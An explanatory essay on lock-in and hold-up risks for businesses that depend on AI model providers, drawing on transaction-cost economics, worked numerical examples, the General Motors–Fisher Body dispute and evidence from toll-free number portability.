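# Lock-in and hold-up risks when people become dependent on AI providers

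## How dependence shifts bargaining power after the deal is made

A customer that has built its work around one supplier may find that switching costs more than it would gain from a better offer elsewhere. Economists call this lock-in. It gives the supplier an opening for hold-up, which means using the customer's past investment to win better terms than the two sides expected when the customer made it. The theory grew out of industries with heavy equipment and long contracts (coal mines, printing presses, car parts), and it applies with few changes to companies that sell access to AI models.

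Suppose a law firm wants an AI assistant to review contracts. Five providers bid with products of similar quality, and the firm picks one. Over the next year, its lawyers write several hundred standing instructions for the assistant, link it to the firm's document store, learn which mistakes to look out for, and pay the provider to fine-tune the model by training it further on the firm's past work. Products of this kind exist. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) uses the example of two competing firms that have each fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT model into a legal assistant. Both depend on OpenAI for the fine-tuning and for answering every user request.

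When the contract comes up for renewal, the other four bidders are still in business, but the law firm would have to redo much of its work to use any of them. Its switching cost is everything it would spend or lose by switching, including money, time, data and learning. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, lists the tasks involved as retraining and re-testing the model, adapting core parts of the application, rebuilding engineering workflows and retraining staff, and warns that the burden may deter even well-resourced organisations. The loss of learning is easy to overlook. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a business that runs one family of models gets better at testing and adapting that family, and that some of the know-how is useless with another.

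### Many bidders before, one partner after

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, called this change the "fundamental transformation". Competition among many bidders for the first contract does not guarantee competition at renewal. If neither side has made lasting investments in the other, the winning bidder must keep matching its rivals to keep the business. Once there are relationship-specific investments, meaning money or effort worth more with the present supplier than with any other, rivals no longer compete on equal terms, and the buyer and seller are left to bargain with each other.

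Some of these investments are visible when the parties sign. Others build up unnoticed as people learn the work and develop a shared shorthand with the other side. The law firm became dependent without deciding to, as it got good at using the product.

Williamson's fundamental transformation often makes both parties dependent on each other, because a supplier that has built special equipment for one buyer can't use it for others. An AI provider is usually less exposed because it sells much the same model to thousands of customers. If a law firm leaves, the provider loses that firm's fees and perhaps some of the work it did to tailor the model.

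### How much more the provider can charge

Suppose switching providers would cost the law firm $120,000, a rival offers an equally good assistant for a yearly price *p*, and the firm expects to need an assistant for three more years. Over that time, leaving would cost the firm 3*p* + 120,000, while staying with a provider that charges *x* more per year than the rival would cost 3(*p* + *x*). Staying is cheaper as long as 3*x* is below 120,000, so the provider can charge up to $40,000 a year more than the rival before the firm gains by leaving.

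Several things can lower this ceiling on the yearly surcharge. If a rival offers $60,000 towards the move, the ceiling falls from $40,000 to $20,000. If a rival's assistant is worth $15,000 a year more to the firm, it falls to $25,000. An exit guarantee is a contractual, technical or legal arrangement that keeps leaving possible at a known, bearable cost. If such a guarantee holds the cost of moving to $30,000, the ceiling falls to $10,000. A shorter horizon raises the ceiling. If the firm expects only one more year of use, it would accept a surcharge of $120,000 in that year, because it has no later years in which to recover the cost of the move.

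The calculation leaves out interest and holds the rival's price fixed for three years. The fixed price is an optimistic assumption, because the firm would become dependent on the rival too after switching.

### What the customer stands to lose

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press to define the sum at stake precisely. The press's owner installs it for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would be worth $1,000 a day elsewhere. It therefore earns 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = $3,000 a day more than it would if the owner moved it. A second publisher at the same site would pay $3,500 a day. The first publisher can therefore push the price down to almost $3,500 before the owner would do better to switch, which lets the publisher capture up to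 $2,000 a day. The owner was only breaking even at $5,500, so every dollar below that is a loss on the original investment.

Klein and colleagues call the $3,000 the quasi-rent and the $2,000 its appropriable part. The smaller number matters for bargaining, so from here on "quasi-rent" means only the appropriable part, the share of an investment's value that the investor loses if the relationship ends. Its size depends on the outside option, the best a party can do without the other. Without a second publisher, the whole $3,000 would have been at risk.

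A quasi-rent can exist without a monopoly. Even if anyone can enter the market and dozens of suppliers compete for each new customer, existing customers can remain exposed to hold-up. The number of AI providers is therefore a poor guide to the bargaining position of a law firm in its third year with one of them.

Time pressure makes a dependent customer more vulnerable to hold-up. Klein and colleagues observed that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not, and suggested that this was because a newspaper can't wait for another printer the way a book can. They also noted that a press owner's threat to pull out is credible even when it would break the contract, because the publisher would be harmed long before a court ruled. A law firm that depends on an AI provider to meet a Friday filing deadline is closer to the newspaper's position than the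 book publisher's.

### What the contract leaves open

Hold-up is possible because nobody can write a contract that settles price, quality and access for every possible future. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), explains that people try to be rational but only partly succeed, and that their limited foresight leaves all complex contracts incomplete, meaning they do not settle what happens in every situation that matters.

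In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual control rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner of the asset. If a publisher's contract with a printer covers one print run and the book sells unexpectedly well, the owner of the press decides whether to print more.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) uses a power plant built beside a coal mine to illustrate how dependence shifts bargaining power. The plant needs pure coal, but the contract doesn't define purity because coal has so many possible impurities that it is hard to specify in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to deliver it. The plant can ask for cleaner coal, but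 the mine can demand a high price because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant a great deal.

The law firm's agreement might promise access to "the provider's legal model" with a stated level of uptime. Two years later, the provider switches to a model that is cheaper to run but worse at handling very long contracts. The provider has still kept its promise, because uptime is perfect and the agreement lets it choose the model.

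*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) reduces control of an asset to one right, the right to exclude others from it. An owner can dismiss a worker and keep the machine, whereas a customer who drops a supplier also loses access to the supplier's machine. Most AI customers are in this second position because they cannot keep the model and replace the company that runs it. The exception is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters others can download and run. A law firm with its own copy can hire any competent contractor to operate it, though it must find the hardware and the people.

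Economists dispute how much of this theory survives its best-known criticism. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that rational parties can contract around future events without describing them. If the parties can foresee what the outcomes will be worth, a sufficiently clever contract can make them reveal the relevant facts later. Hart and Moore replied that such contracts fail when the parties cannot bind themselves never to renegotiate. A VoxEU essay on Hart's Nobel Prize says the criticism turned nearly all of his recent work away from residual control. Maskin and Tirole's criticism has less force for the law firm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that providers often offer terms customers cannot negotiate, and a firm that must accept a standard form cannot propose the kind of contract Maskin and Tirole had in mind.

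### How the fear of hold-up reduces investment

The risk of hold-up can do damage before anyone raises a price. To avoid depending on one mine, the owner of Hart's power plant might build it equally far from several and pay more for transport. For the same reason, the law firm might skip the fine-tuning and keep its instructions generic. Williamson treats this as a design choice in which the buyer accepts somewhat lower performance to be less dependent.

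A small model can quantify the sacrifice. The firm spends *I* (in thousands of dollars) on building its work around the assistant. This creates a value of 20√*I*, so each further thousand adds less than the one before. The firm spends the money first and bargains with the provider afterwards. The model assumes that the two then split equally whatever they would lose by parting, that the provider makes no investment of its own, that neither pays the other up front, and that the contract cannot set *I*.

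If the firm keeps all the value, it chooses *I* to maximize 20√*I* − *I*. One more unit of investment adds 10/√*I* in value and costs 1. The two are equal when √*I* = 10, so the firm invests 100. The value is then 200, and the net surplus, value minus investment, is 100.

If the investment is instead worthless with any other provider, its whole value is quasi-rent. The firm gets half of that value, 10√*I*, but still bears the full cost. One more unit of spending now brings the firm 5/√*I*, so it stops investing at *I* = 25, where that return equals 1. The value falls to 100 and the net surplus to 75.

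Portability, the ability to take data, settings or other assets to a new supplier in usable form, changes the bargain even if the firm never moves. If 60% of the value is portable, the firm could take that much to another supplier, so the two sides bargain over only the other 40% and split it equally. The firm therefore keeps 60 + 20 = 80% of the total value of 20√*I*, or 16√*I*. One more unit of investment brings the firm 8/√*I*, so it invests until that return falls to 1, at *I* = 64. The total value is then 160 and the net surplus is 96.

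| Case | Share the firm keeps | Investment | Value | Net surplus | Firm's gain | Provider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps everything | 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Nothing portable, equal split | 50% | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 60% portable | 80% | 64 | 160 | 96 | 64 | 32 |

Partial portability recovers much of the lost surplus, because making the first fifth of the value portable recovers 9 of the 25 units, while the last fifth recovers only 1. The law firm can do some of this itself by putting effort into things that any assistant could use, such as a set of old contracts with known answers for testing any provider's model. *Going Headless?* (2026), which advises companies selling AI for a single trade, recommends assets of this kind: evaluation tools, professional review procedures, the firm's own data, and links to its record systems.

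The provider, however, loses from portability. Its gain falls from 50 to 32, while the firm's rises from 25 to 64. If upfront payments were possible, the firm could buy the right to portable data for any sum between 18 and 39 and leave both sides better off. Without portability, providers competing for new customers might give up their expected 50 as an opening discount (low prices first, higher ones later), leaving the law firm with 75. But the firm would still invest only 25, because the discount does not depend on how much it invests. Hart makes the same point about the mine, where an upfront payment solves the problem only if the contract can specify the investment. A contract can specify where to build a power plant, but it can hardly specify how much thought lawyers put into their instructions.

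Hold-up gets worse when more parties must agree to a deal. In an example from Hart and Moore, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that a rich passenger values at 240. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the passenger, expects half the value, or 120, and learns the cuisine. If the skipper owns it, all three must agree, and the chef expects only a third, or 80, which is too little to justify learning it. A law firm that rents its assistant from a software company, which rents the model from an AI provider, may also have two parties to satisfy.

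This argument assumes that people foresee hold-up and are deterred by it. Engel and Helland (2024), in *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?*, tested part of the claim by asking participants at what price they would sell the chance to enter a profitable but risky exchange. In one version, only bad luck could cause the loss, while in others another participant could choose to take the money. About a quarter of the student participants were more reluctant to enter than their dislike of risk could explain. The share exceeded a third in a second sample, made up of people aged thirty or more with negotiating experience, when they dealt with a random partner. Among the students, average prices in the full two-sided exchange did not differ significantly from those in the version with luck alone. So a minority do fear hold-up, but the experiment measured willingness to enter a deal, not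 how much people invest after entering one.

### When leverage for the customer weakens the supplier

The advice changes once the model includes the provider's own investment. In Hart's example, the power plant can end the hold-up by buying the mine. But the mine's manager then needs the new owner's permission to try a better way of digging and expects the owner to take part of the gain, so the manager has less reason to look for better methods.

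The same can happen to an AI provider. Suppose the provider spends *J* on tailoring the assistant to the law firm, say by building a checker for legal citations, and this adds 20√*J* in value. With an equal split, the provider invests 25 and the tailoring yields a net surplus of 75. The firm's own investment also yields 75, so the total is 150. If the law firm instead gets 80% of the value from both investments, its own investment rises to 64 and yields 96, but the provider invests only 4 and its tailoring yields 36. The total drops to 132. If the firm gets 80% of the value from only its own investment, and the two still share the gains from tailoring equally, the total is 96 + 75 = 171. In this respect, a right to take one's own data and instructions elsewhere is much safer than a right to the supplier's improvements.

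Dependence can instead reduce a supplier's effort when that effort goes into preventing harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that can spend money to prevent its AI system from causing harm and that faces penalties when evidence of harm comes to light. Some of that evidence comes from the customer's monitoring. A locked-in customer has little use for the evidence, since it can neither threaten to leave nor easily obtain compensation, so it monitors less and the vendor does less to prevent harm. In their worked example, which uses illustrative parameters, cutting an index of switching costs from 9 to 1 raises the vendor's preventive effort from 0.23 to 0.33, against an ideal of 0.60, and lowers the probability of harm from 0.37 to 0.27. Adding strong independent audits raises effort to the ideal. Effort depends on monitoring here because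 the vendor is trying to avoid penalties, unlike the supplier in Hart's mine, who works for a share of the gains and does less when the customer takes more of them.

### Price, quality, permitted use and continued access

A supplier can use its position without changing the headline price. *Going Headless?* describes partnerships in which a specialist AI company reaches its users through a larger assistant and the two share the revenue. The percentage split can stay fixed while the larger partner changes how much traffic it sends, how it credits sales, what it refunds, or where it displays the product. Similarly, the law firm's supplier could keep the same fee per lawyer but lower the monthly limit on use.

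It is harder to hold a provider to a level of quality than to a price, because the customer must first notice the change and then show that it breaches an obligation. The provider also sets the policy on permitted use. If it decides that its assistant can no longer help with some category of case, the firm's investment in that category immediately loses its value. The firm can also lose access through a closed account or through deprecation, a provider's announced withdrawal of a model version.

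The $40,000 ceiling applies to the first three combined. If a weaker model costs the law firm $25,000 a year in extra checking, the provider can raise its price by only $15,000 a year before the firm would do better elsewhere. Withdrawal, however, forces the firm to pay the $120,000 whether or not the provider gains anything, so a customer can bear the full cost of dependence without any hold-up. Economists have argued for decades about whether suppliers press their advantage in practice or hold back to protect their reputation, using the case of General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body.

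### Dependence on one provider and dependence on AI

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a business that uses AI two outside options, changing provider or no longer using AI. Each option sets a different limit on how much a provider can raise its price. Suppose the assistant, at the rival's price, saves the law firm $300,000 a year compared with lawyers working unaided. As long as an equal rival is available, the firm's provider can charge at most $40,000 a year extra. If all providers raised their prices together, the firm would accept an increase of up to $300,000 a year before going back to working without AI, and even more if it had stopped training junior lawyers to do the work unaided.

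When the dependence is on one provider, the law firm can practise multi-homing, which means using several competing suppliers at once. A router, software that sends requests to any of several models through one interface, makes this easier. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that such tools will lower switching costs over time. It also predicts that, even in a market with many providers, customers will stay dependent on one if they have built their product around one model's features, its fine-tuning, or the amount of text it can take in at once. Even with a router, what the lawyers have learned about one model's mistakes does not carry over to another.

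A router also doesn't help if rival providers lack spare capacity. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* raises the possibility that each provider has limited capacity for running its model, so that the cost of serving one more client rises sharply. The law firm would then be tied to its provider even if all its documents and instructions were portable.

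## General Motors and Fisher Body: does hold-up happen, and what restrains it?

The best-known example of hold-up comes from the American car industry of the 1920s. General Motors (GM) relied on one supplier, Fisher Body, for the bodies of its closed cars, and in 1926 it bought that supplier outright. Klein and colleagues argued in 1978 that GM did so to escape hold-up. The example drew little interest at first. The economist Ronald Coase, quoted in *The holdup game* (2020), said he changed that in 1987 when he told a conference at Yale that contracts could generally deal with such threats. The debate that followed lasted two decades and produced far more evidence than the 1978 paper had used.

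### A ten-year contract at cost plus 17.6%

Six brothers ran Fisher Body, the largest body maker in the industry, when most cars still had open bodies. In 1919 GM paid $27.6 million for 60% of the company and agreed to buy its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. The purchase did not give GM control, because for the first five years its shares were held in a voting trust whose four trustees, two from each side, could act only unanimously, and GM chose only half of the directors.

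Exclusivity protected Fisher Body, which had to pay for plants and metal-shaping dies that suited only GM's cars. Without that protection, GM could have threatened to take its orders elsewhere once Fisher had spent the money. GM needed protection too, because it had promised to buy from one supplier, so the contract fixed the price at cost plus 17.6% (GM had asked for 15%) and barred Fisher from charging GM more than other buyers paid for similar bodies.

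The weakness of the pricing formula was how it defined cost. Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, explains that the formula covered variable costs such as labour and transport, and that the 17.6% markup presumably paid for capital and overheads. If Fisher spent an extra $100 on shipping, GM owed it $117.60. If Fisher instead built a plant next door to GM to save the shipping, it bore the capital cost itself and lost the markup on shipping.

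This mattered little until demand surged. Closed cars rose from 17% of industry sales in 1920 to 72% in 1926, and GM's output rose from about 587,000 vehicles in 1924 to 1.23 million in 1926. According to the 1978 account, Fisher exploited the surge by using too much labour and too little machinery, and by refusing to put its plants beside GM's. GM found this intolerable and bought the remaining 40% of Fisher.

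### What the archives showed

In 2000 three papers disputed this account using company letters and testimony from a later antitrust trial. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found that Fisher had built nearly all its new plants close to a GM factory. GM had paid for at least one of them. He also found no evidence of wasteful production methods, and thought it implausible that Fisher had used them, because it would have lost its other customers.

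Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, offered other reasons for the merger. GM wanted to keep the brothers because they had knowledge of closed bodies that it lacked, and it wanted to design bodies and chassis together now that it was bringing out new models every year. It also wanted all of Fisher's capacity. In 1925 Chevrolet, a GM division, had to cut production because it was short of bodies, while Fisher was expanding a plant for Chrysler. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, concluded that the relationship before the merger "exhibited trust rather than opportunism". *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) summarises their alternative explanation as better coordination of production and inventories.

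Klein gave up much of the original story about location. By his own count, 12 of the 14 plants that Fisher added between 1919 and 1924 stood near GM factories. He now placed the hold-up in Flint, Michigan, in 1925. GM wanted Fisher to make Buick bodies next to the Buick factory there, but Fisher insisted on making them in Detroit and shipping them 57 miles. Coase and Freeland both accept that this dispute happened. Coase used it to explain why a GM executive had told him in 1932 that the company bought Fisher to get body plants beside its assembly plants.

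The two sides agree on the 1919 terms, the sensible location of the early plants, the refusal at Flint and the merger. They disagree about whether Fisher could have exploited GM in 1925 and whether it meant to.

One doubt is whether the two companies kept the cost-plus formula. Freeland cites a history of GM according to which they dropped it in 1924, which would have removed any profit from needless shipping. Klein replies that the letters behind that claim deal only with the brothers' employment, and that Fisher's directors told shareholders in May 1926 that the 1919 contract was still running and had been "exceedingly profitable". Klein's reply is more convincing, though the directors did not mention the formula itself. In a later exchange, reported in Peter Klein's blog post *GM-Fisher* (2008), Victor Goldberg questioned whether the contract had ever been legally enforceable, and Benjamin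 Klein answered that both companies had treated it as binding.

It is harder to settle whether GM controlled Fisher Body. Freeland argues that GM could have used its 60% stake to stop any abuse once the voting trust expired in October 1924. GM's president, Alfred Sloan, testified that the company still had to respect the minority shareholders' rights and could not adjust the contract, but he was speaking almost thirty years after the events.

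Freeland also points out that from 1924 the brothers' bonuses depended on GM's shares. Klein answers that the brothers owned about 20% of Fisher Body and only about 1.6% of GM. On those figures, $100 of needless shipping would have brought Fisher a profit of $17.60 and the brothers $3.52. GM would have paid $117.60 and recovered $10.56 as part-owner, and the brothers' share of its net loss would have been $1.71. Their net gain would have been $1.81 per $100 wasted, before counting the capital they avoided spending at Flint. That seems a small gain for the risk, given that three of them sat on GM's executive committee.

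Fisher's refusal also has an innocent explanation. The contract had four years left, after which a plant in Flint would have been worth little to anyone but GM, and GM could have forced worse terms on Fisher. Klein agrees that Fisher had reason to hesitate, but argues that it could have asked for a longer contract. He thinks it instead kept billing GM for bodies from Detroit to extract a large payment, which GM made by buying the company for well above its market price. Freeland instead attributes the premium to Sloan, who vetoed a plan to push the price down because he feared that the Fisher brothers would leave.

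Klein changed his account again in *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009), which dates Fisher's reluctance to build beside GM's factories to 1922 and argues that a hold-up could have taken place even though every new plant of 1922–24 was built in the right place. A threat can win better terms without being carried out. That is sound economics, but it makes the claim much harder to test, since well-placed plants no longer count against it.

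Fisher Body is therefore weak evidence that suppliers commonly exploit captive customers. Even in Klein's 2000 account, the contract worked well for more than five years before any hold-up. He mentions a clearer case in passing. Lear, the only seat supplier for Ford's 1996 Taurus, at one point asked for another $4 million for engineering plus $70 more per seat. Ford had no other source and paid large sums to get acceptable seats.

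### When restraint pays

Coase and Klein disagree less about what restrains hold-up than their dispute suggests. Both see the need for future business as the usual check on opportunism. Coase's favourite example was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee firm that made car frames on highly specialised equipment, mainly for GM, and stayed on good terms with GM for decades. Klein describes a "self-enforcing range" of conditions in which each side would lose more if the relationship ended than it could gain by a hold-up.

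Economists call an agreement that works this way a relational contract, meaning one that the parties keep for the sake of future dealings, whether or not a court would enforce it. Suppose a supplier can make a one-off gain *G* by exploiting its customers, and will then lose *L* in profit every year, starting next year. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year's profit relative to this year's. The future losses are worth *L*δ + *L*δ² + *L*δ³ and so on, which adds up to *L*δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if

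*G* ≤ *L*δ/(1 − δ).

With *G* = 50 and *L* = 10, a supplier with δ = 0.9 would gain 50 by exploiting its customers but suffer losses worth 90, so it doesn't exploit them. At δ = 0.8 the losses are worth only 40, so it does. The threshold is about δ = 0.83. The formula assumes that customers notice at once, can leave within the year and never come back. The table keeps the gain at 50 and relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

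| Situation | δ | Value of future losses | Does restraint pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 90 | Yes |
| Supplier cares less about the future | 0.8 | 40 | No |
| Even chance that customers never notice | 0.9 | 45 | No |
| Customers cannot leave for four years | 0.9 | 59 | Yes, narrowly |
| Yearly loss grows by 5% a year | 0.8 | 50 | Just |
| Yearly loss shrinks by 10% a year | 0.9 | 47 | No |

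Visibility matters because *L* includes the profit from customers who hear about the episode and never sign up. Potential customers can all see a price rise on a public list, but they may never hear about a slightly worse model or a hard bargain at one client's renewal. If a supplier's existing customers are thoroughly locked in, the profit from new customers may be the main thing it has to lose.

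When a market is growing, companies have more future business to lose by taking advantage of their trading partners. Klein suggests that Japanese carmakers could rely on short, loosely written contracts with their parts suppliers partly because everyone expected demand to keep rising. An AI provider that is still signing up customers quickly has a similar reason to treat existing ones well, but that reason weakens as fewer potential customers remain.

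Klein saw that growth alone can't explain what happened at Fisher Body. GM's larger orders raised what Fisher could gain from a hold-up, but they also raised the value of keeping GM's business. If *G* and *L* both double, the comparison comes out the same. His tentative answer is that closed bodies had become so essential that Fisher could now threaten the whole of GM's business. If *G* triples to 150 while *L* rises only to 15, restraint fails even at δ = 0.9, because keeping GM's business is worth 135 to Fisher and a hold-up is worth 150. The same could happen to the law firm from the earlier example if its AI assistant went from drafting occasional memos to handling every court filing, while the fees it paid the provider rose only modestly.

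Financial distress lowers δ. With interest at 5% and a 5% yearly chance that the supplier goes out of business, δ is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.9. If the chance of failure rises to 16%, δ falls to 0.8 and the supplier in the example no longer refrains from hold-up, even though nothing about its customers has changed.

Financial distress may later have led the Fisher brothers to hold up GM. The Depression left them with heavy debts, and in 1931 they sold 500,000 GM shares to pay them off. By then they were GM employees, and in 1934 they threatened to leave together unless they received options on its stock. Freeland quotes a letter that called the demand "almost a 'hold up'", and GM gave in. Klein gives a more charitable explanation, that the brothers had been paid mostly through their GM shares and needed a new reason to stay without them.

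A long exclusive contract also weakens restraint because it delays the customer's departure. In the table, a four-year delay cuts the deterrent from 90 to 59, and a supplier that can repeat the hold-up in each of those years could gain more than 50. GM was in this position in 1925. Klein argues that the clause meant to protect Fisher from GM had given Fisher a much larger hold over GM. An AI customer that signs a long commitment to get a discount takes a similar risk unless the contract also covers quality and permitted use.

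### Why General Motors bought its supplier

GM could have paid Fisher a lump sum and signed a better contract. Klein argues that it bought Fisher instead because the new contract would soon have failed too. With models changing every year, GM could no longer say far in advance what it would need, and a supplier might later use any fixed term against it. As the owner, GM could give instructions. The day after completing the purchase, it announced a $40 million expansion that included $5 million for making bodies in Flint. The Detroit plant closed in 1927.

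This fits the idea of residual control rights, but Klein points out that owning the machines would not have been enough. If GM had bought all the dies and leased them to an independent Fisher Body, Fisher could still have decided where to build. GM needed authority over the managers as well as the equipment. The events of 1934 suggest that this authority had limits, since the brothers could still leave with knowledge that GM had failed to acquire in eight years of ownership.

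Ownership also had disadvantages. GM gave $136 million of its own stock for shares with a market value of $92.3 million, and Klein accepts that integration weakens individual incentives. As a cheaper alternative, Ford owned the specialised tooling and inspected its suppliers' accounts while it continued to buy most of its bodies from outside firms until 1939, though Klein doubts that this worked well.

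Few AI customers could buy their supplier, as GM did. By 1926 GM bought about 90% of Fisher's output and already held most of its shares, so the purchase was large but affordable. The law firm is one of thousands of clients, and its $120,000 switching cost is tiny compared with the price of an AI company. Buying a small stake would not help much either, if GM's 60% stake was not enough to get Fisher to build one plant in Flint.

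Ford's arrangement is easier to imitate. The law firm's equivalent of Ford's tooling is the set of instructions and test cases that would work with any assistant. The firm could go further by running an open-weight model itself, but it would still depend on whoever develops the next one.

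## Phone numbers, VMware and Microsoft 365: what locked-in customers pay

Few locked-in customers can negotiate with their supplier as General Motors did. Most face a price list that the supplier wrote for thousands of buyers, often after it attracted them with a generous first offer. Lock-in costs them money overall if they pay more in later surcharges than they saved at the start.

### A discount first, a surcharge later

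*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) sets out the standard model of this trade. Two identical sellers compete for one customer, who buys one unit now and one later. Suppose each unit costs a seller 10 to supply, and switching sellers between purchases costs the customer 4. Neither seller can commit now to its later price.

The model is easiest to solve backwards, starting with the second purchase. The seller that lost the first sale offers its product at 10, its cost. Moving would cost the customer another 4, so the current seller can charge just under 14 and keep the business, earning about 4. Both sellers know this at the start, so each is willing to lose up to 4 to win the customer, and competition drives the first price down to 6.

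The customer pays 6 + 14 = 20, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost (10 + 10). The seller loses 4 on the first sale and earns 4 on the second, so it breaks even. Lock-in changes the timing of the customer's payments but not their total. Farrell and Klemperer add that the first price is not predatory, even though it is below cost.

The result also holds in a market that new customers enter every year. Suppose each customer has a 75% chance of needing the product again the following year, and ignore interest. If new sellers can enter freely, they charge 7. Established sellers charge 11, because a customer who left would pay 7 to a new seller plus 4 to switch. On average, a customer needs the product for four years and pays 7 + 11 + 11 + 11 = 40, or 10 a year.

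### Where the early discount falls short

Small changes to the two-purchase model leave the customer worse off. The table gives some examples, with 20 as the benchmark.

| Case | First price | Later price | Lost quality | Total cost to customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Standard model | 6 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| Short-sighted buyer, sellers with different costs | 9 | 14 | 0 | 23 |
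| Sellers spend the 4 on advertising | 10 | 14 | 0 | 24 |
| Switching cost of 14, no price below zero | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Contract fixes later price but not quality | 9 | 10 | 4 | 23 |

In the standard model, buyers who look only at today's price lose nothing by being short-sighted. Both sellers will charge 14 later, so these buyers still pay 6 now and 20 in all. Short-sightedness becomes expensive when the sellers differ. Suppose seller A's later cost stays at 10 but seller B's falls to 7. If A wins the first sale, it can charge only 11 later, because B could supply the customer for 7 plus the 4 for moving. If B wins, it can charge 14 and earn 7.

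Seller A can therefore charge as little as 9 now and 11 later, for a total of 20. B will charge 14 later, so it must charge 6 now to match that total if the buyer is far-sighted. A short-sighted buyer compares only the first prices, so B can win by charging just under 9, and the buyer ends up paying just under 23. B is the more efficient seller, but it charges more later because its customers have a worse alternative.

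Weak price competition at the start has a similar effect. If sellers compete for customers through advertising and sales staff instead of lower prices, they still break even, but the customer never receives the discount of 4. Very deep discounts are also impractical. With a switching cost of 14, the first price in the model would be −4, and a seller that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and never came back.

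Even when an upfront discount fully makes up for later overcharges, it can distort what people buy. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of a printer sold below cost that needs expensive ink. Buyers choose a better printer than they need and then print too little.

New competitors keep the later price down, but switching costs can make it easier or harder for them to enter. A newcomer that wants only new customers may find entry easy, because an established seller that must charge everyone the same price tends to keep it high to profit from its existing customers. Entry is much harder for a newcomer that needs those existing customers. Suppose it can supply the product for 8 but must win most of the market to cover its fixed costs, and switching costs each existing customer 4. The established seller can cut its price to 10 without making a loss, and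 the newcomer would then have to charge less than 6 to win those customers. It stays out, and new customers, who have no switching cost, lose a supplier that could have served them more cheaply.

Sellers can make switching harder. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit.

A price guarantee can leave the customer worse off if the contract doesn't also fix quality. Suppose the contract sets the later price at 10. The seller can then cut quality until the customer is 4 worse off, but this might save the seller only 1, so it will offer a first discount of only 1. The customer pays 9 + 10 and loses 4 in quality, a total of 23, and would have done better without the guarantee. Farrell and Shapiro, in a 1989 paper that Farrell and Klemperer cite, call this the Principle of Negative Protection. A customer that will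 lose out later anyway should prefer to lose out through a higher price, because the seller will then offer a bigger discount at the start.

A seller may want to avoid this, since customers who fear a bad deal later pay less at the outset. Farrell and Klemperer mention companies that license their product to a second supplier, which gives buyers an alternative.

None of this proves that switching costs raise prices on average, because sellers competing for new customers may give away more than they later recover. Farrell and Klemperer think higher prices are more likely, because customers who expect to stay with a supplier for years care less about a discount now, particularly if they suspect it means a higher price later. They had little evidence, and it was mixed. Laboratory experiments supported their view, but a model fitted to sales of orange juice and margarine predicted that switching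 costs lower prices.

### Toll-free numbers: a switching cost that ended on a known date

Telephone regulation offers a better test, because regulators have removed one large switching cost without changing the product. Until 1993, an American company that wanted a new carrier for its toll-free calls had to give up its 800 number, because the three digits after 800 identified the carrier. Companies had printed these numbers on advertisements, stationery and business cards. From 1 May 1993, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, required local phone companies to use a system that could send calls for any 800 number to any carrier.

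The FCC also required carriers to charge new and existing customers the same price. AT&T could not charge one company 6 and another 14, so it had to set a single price in between. In theory, number portability could have raised or lowered that price. Carriers had a reason to charge less because existing customers could now leave more easily, but winning a new customer was also worth less, which was a reason to charge more. The second effect should be strong in a growing market, and toll-free traffic grew almost ninefold between 1985 and 1999.

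Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* examined 219 AT&T contracts filed between February 1990 and October 1994. Some included toll-free service. The others covered only ordinary long-distance calls and served as a comparison group, because customers had always been able to keep their numbers when they changed long-distance carrier.

Prices fell by 7.8% on contracts with toll-free service and did not change significantly on the rest. Toll-free calls made up only 31% of the average contract. Viard used that share and the part of the fall that came after portability took effect to estimate that toll-free prices themselves fell by about 14%. Data on toll-free services that AT&T and its rival MCI sold separately gave a similar figure, while the two companies' prices for ordinary calls again showed no significant effect.

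Almost half of the 7.8% drop came after the FCC decided on portability in August 1991 but before customers could use it. This suggests that customers were looking ahead. If they had ignored the future, AT&T would have had good reason to keep charging its captive customers more until portability took effect.

Margins fell by an extra 2.4% for each doubling in contract size. Bigger companies had presumably spent more on publicising their numbers, so AT&T had been able to charge them more.

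Contracts ran for 3.7 years on average, and a portable number would have been of little use to a company with years left on its contract. The FCC therefore let customers cancel contracts still in force when portability began, and AT&T renegotiated many of them before then.

Customers also paid higher prices while they waited for portability. The technology existed in 1987, but the court overseeing AT&T's break-up had ruled that the patent rights belonged to AT&T. Viard estimates that the ruling delayed the lower prices by six years.

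### Mobile numbers: lower prices, and sometimes a bigger leader

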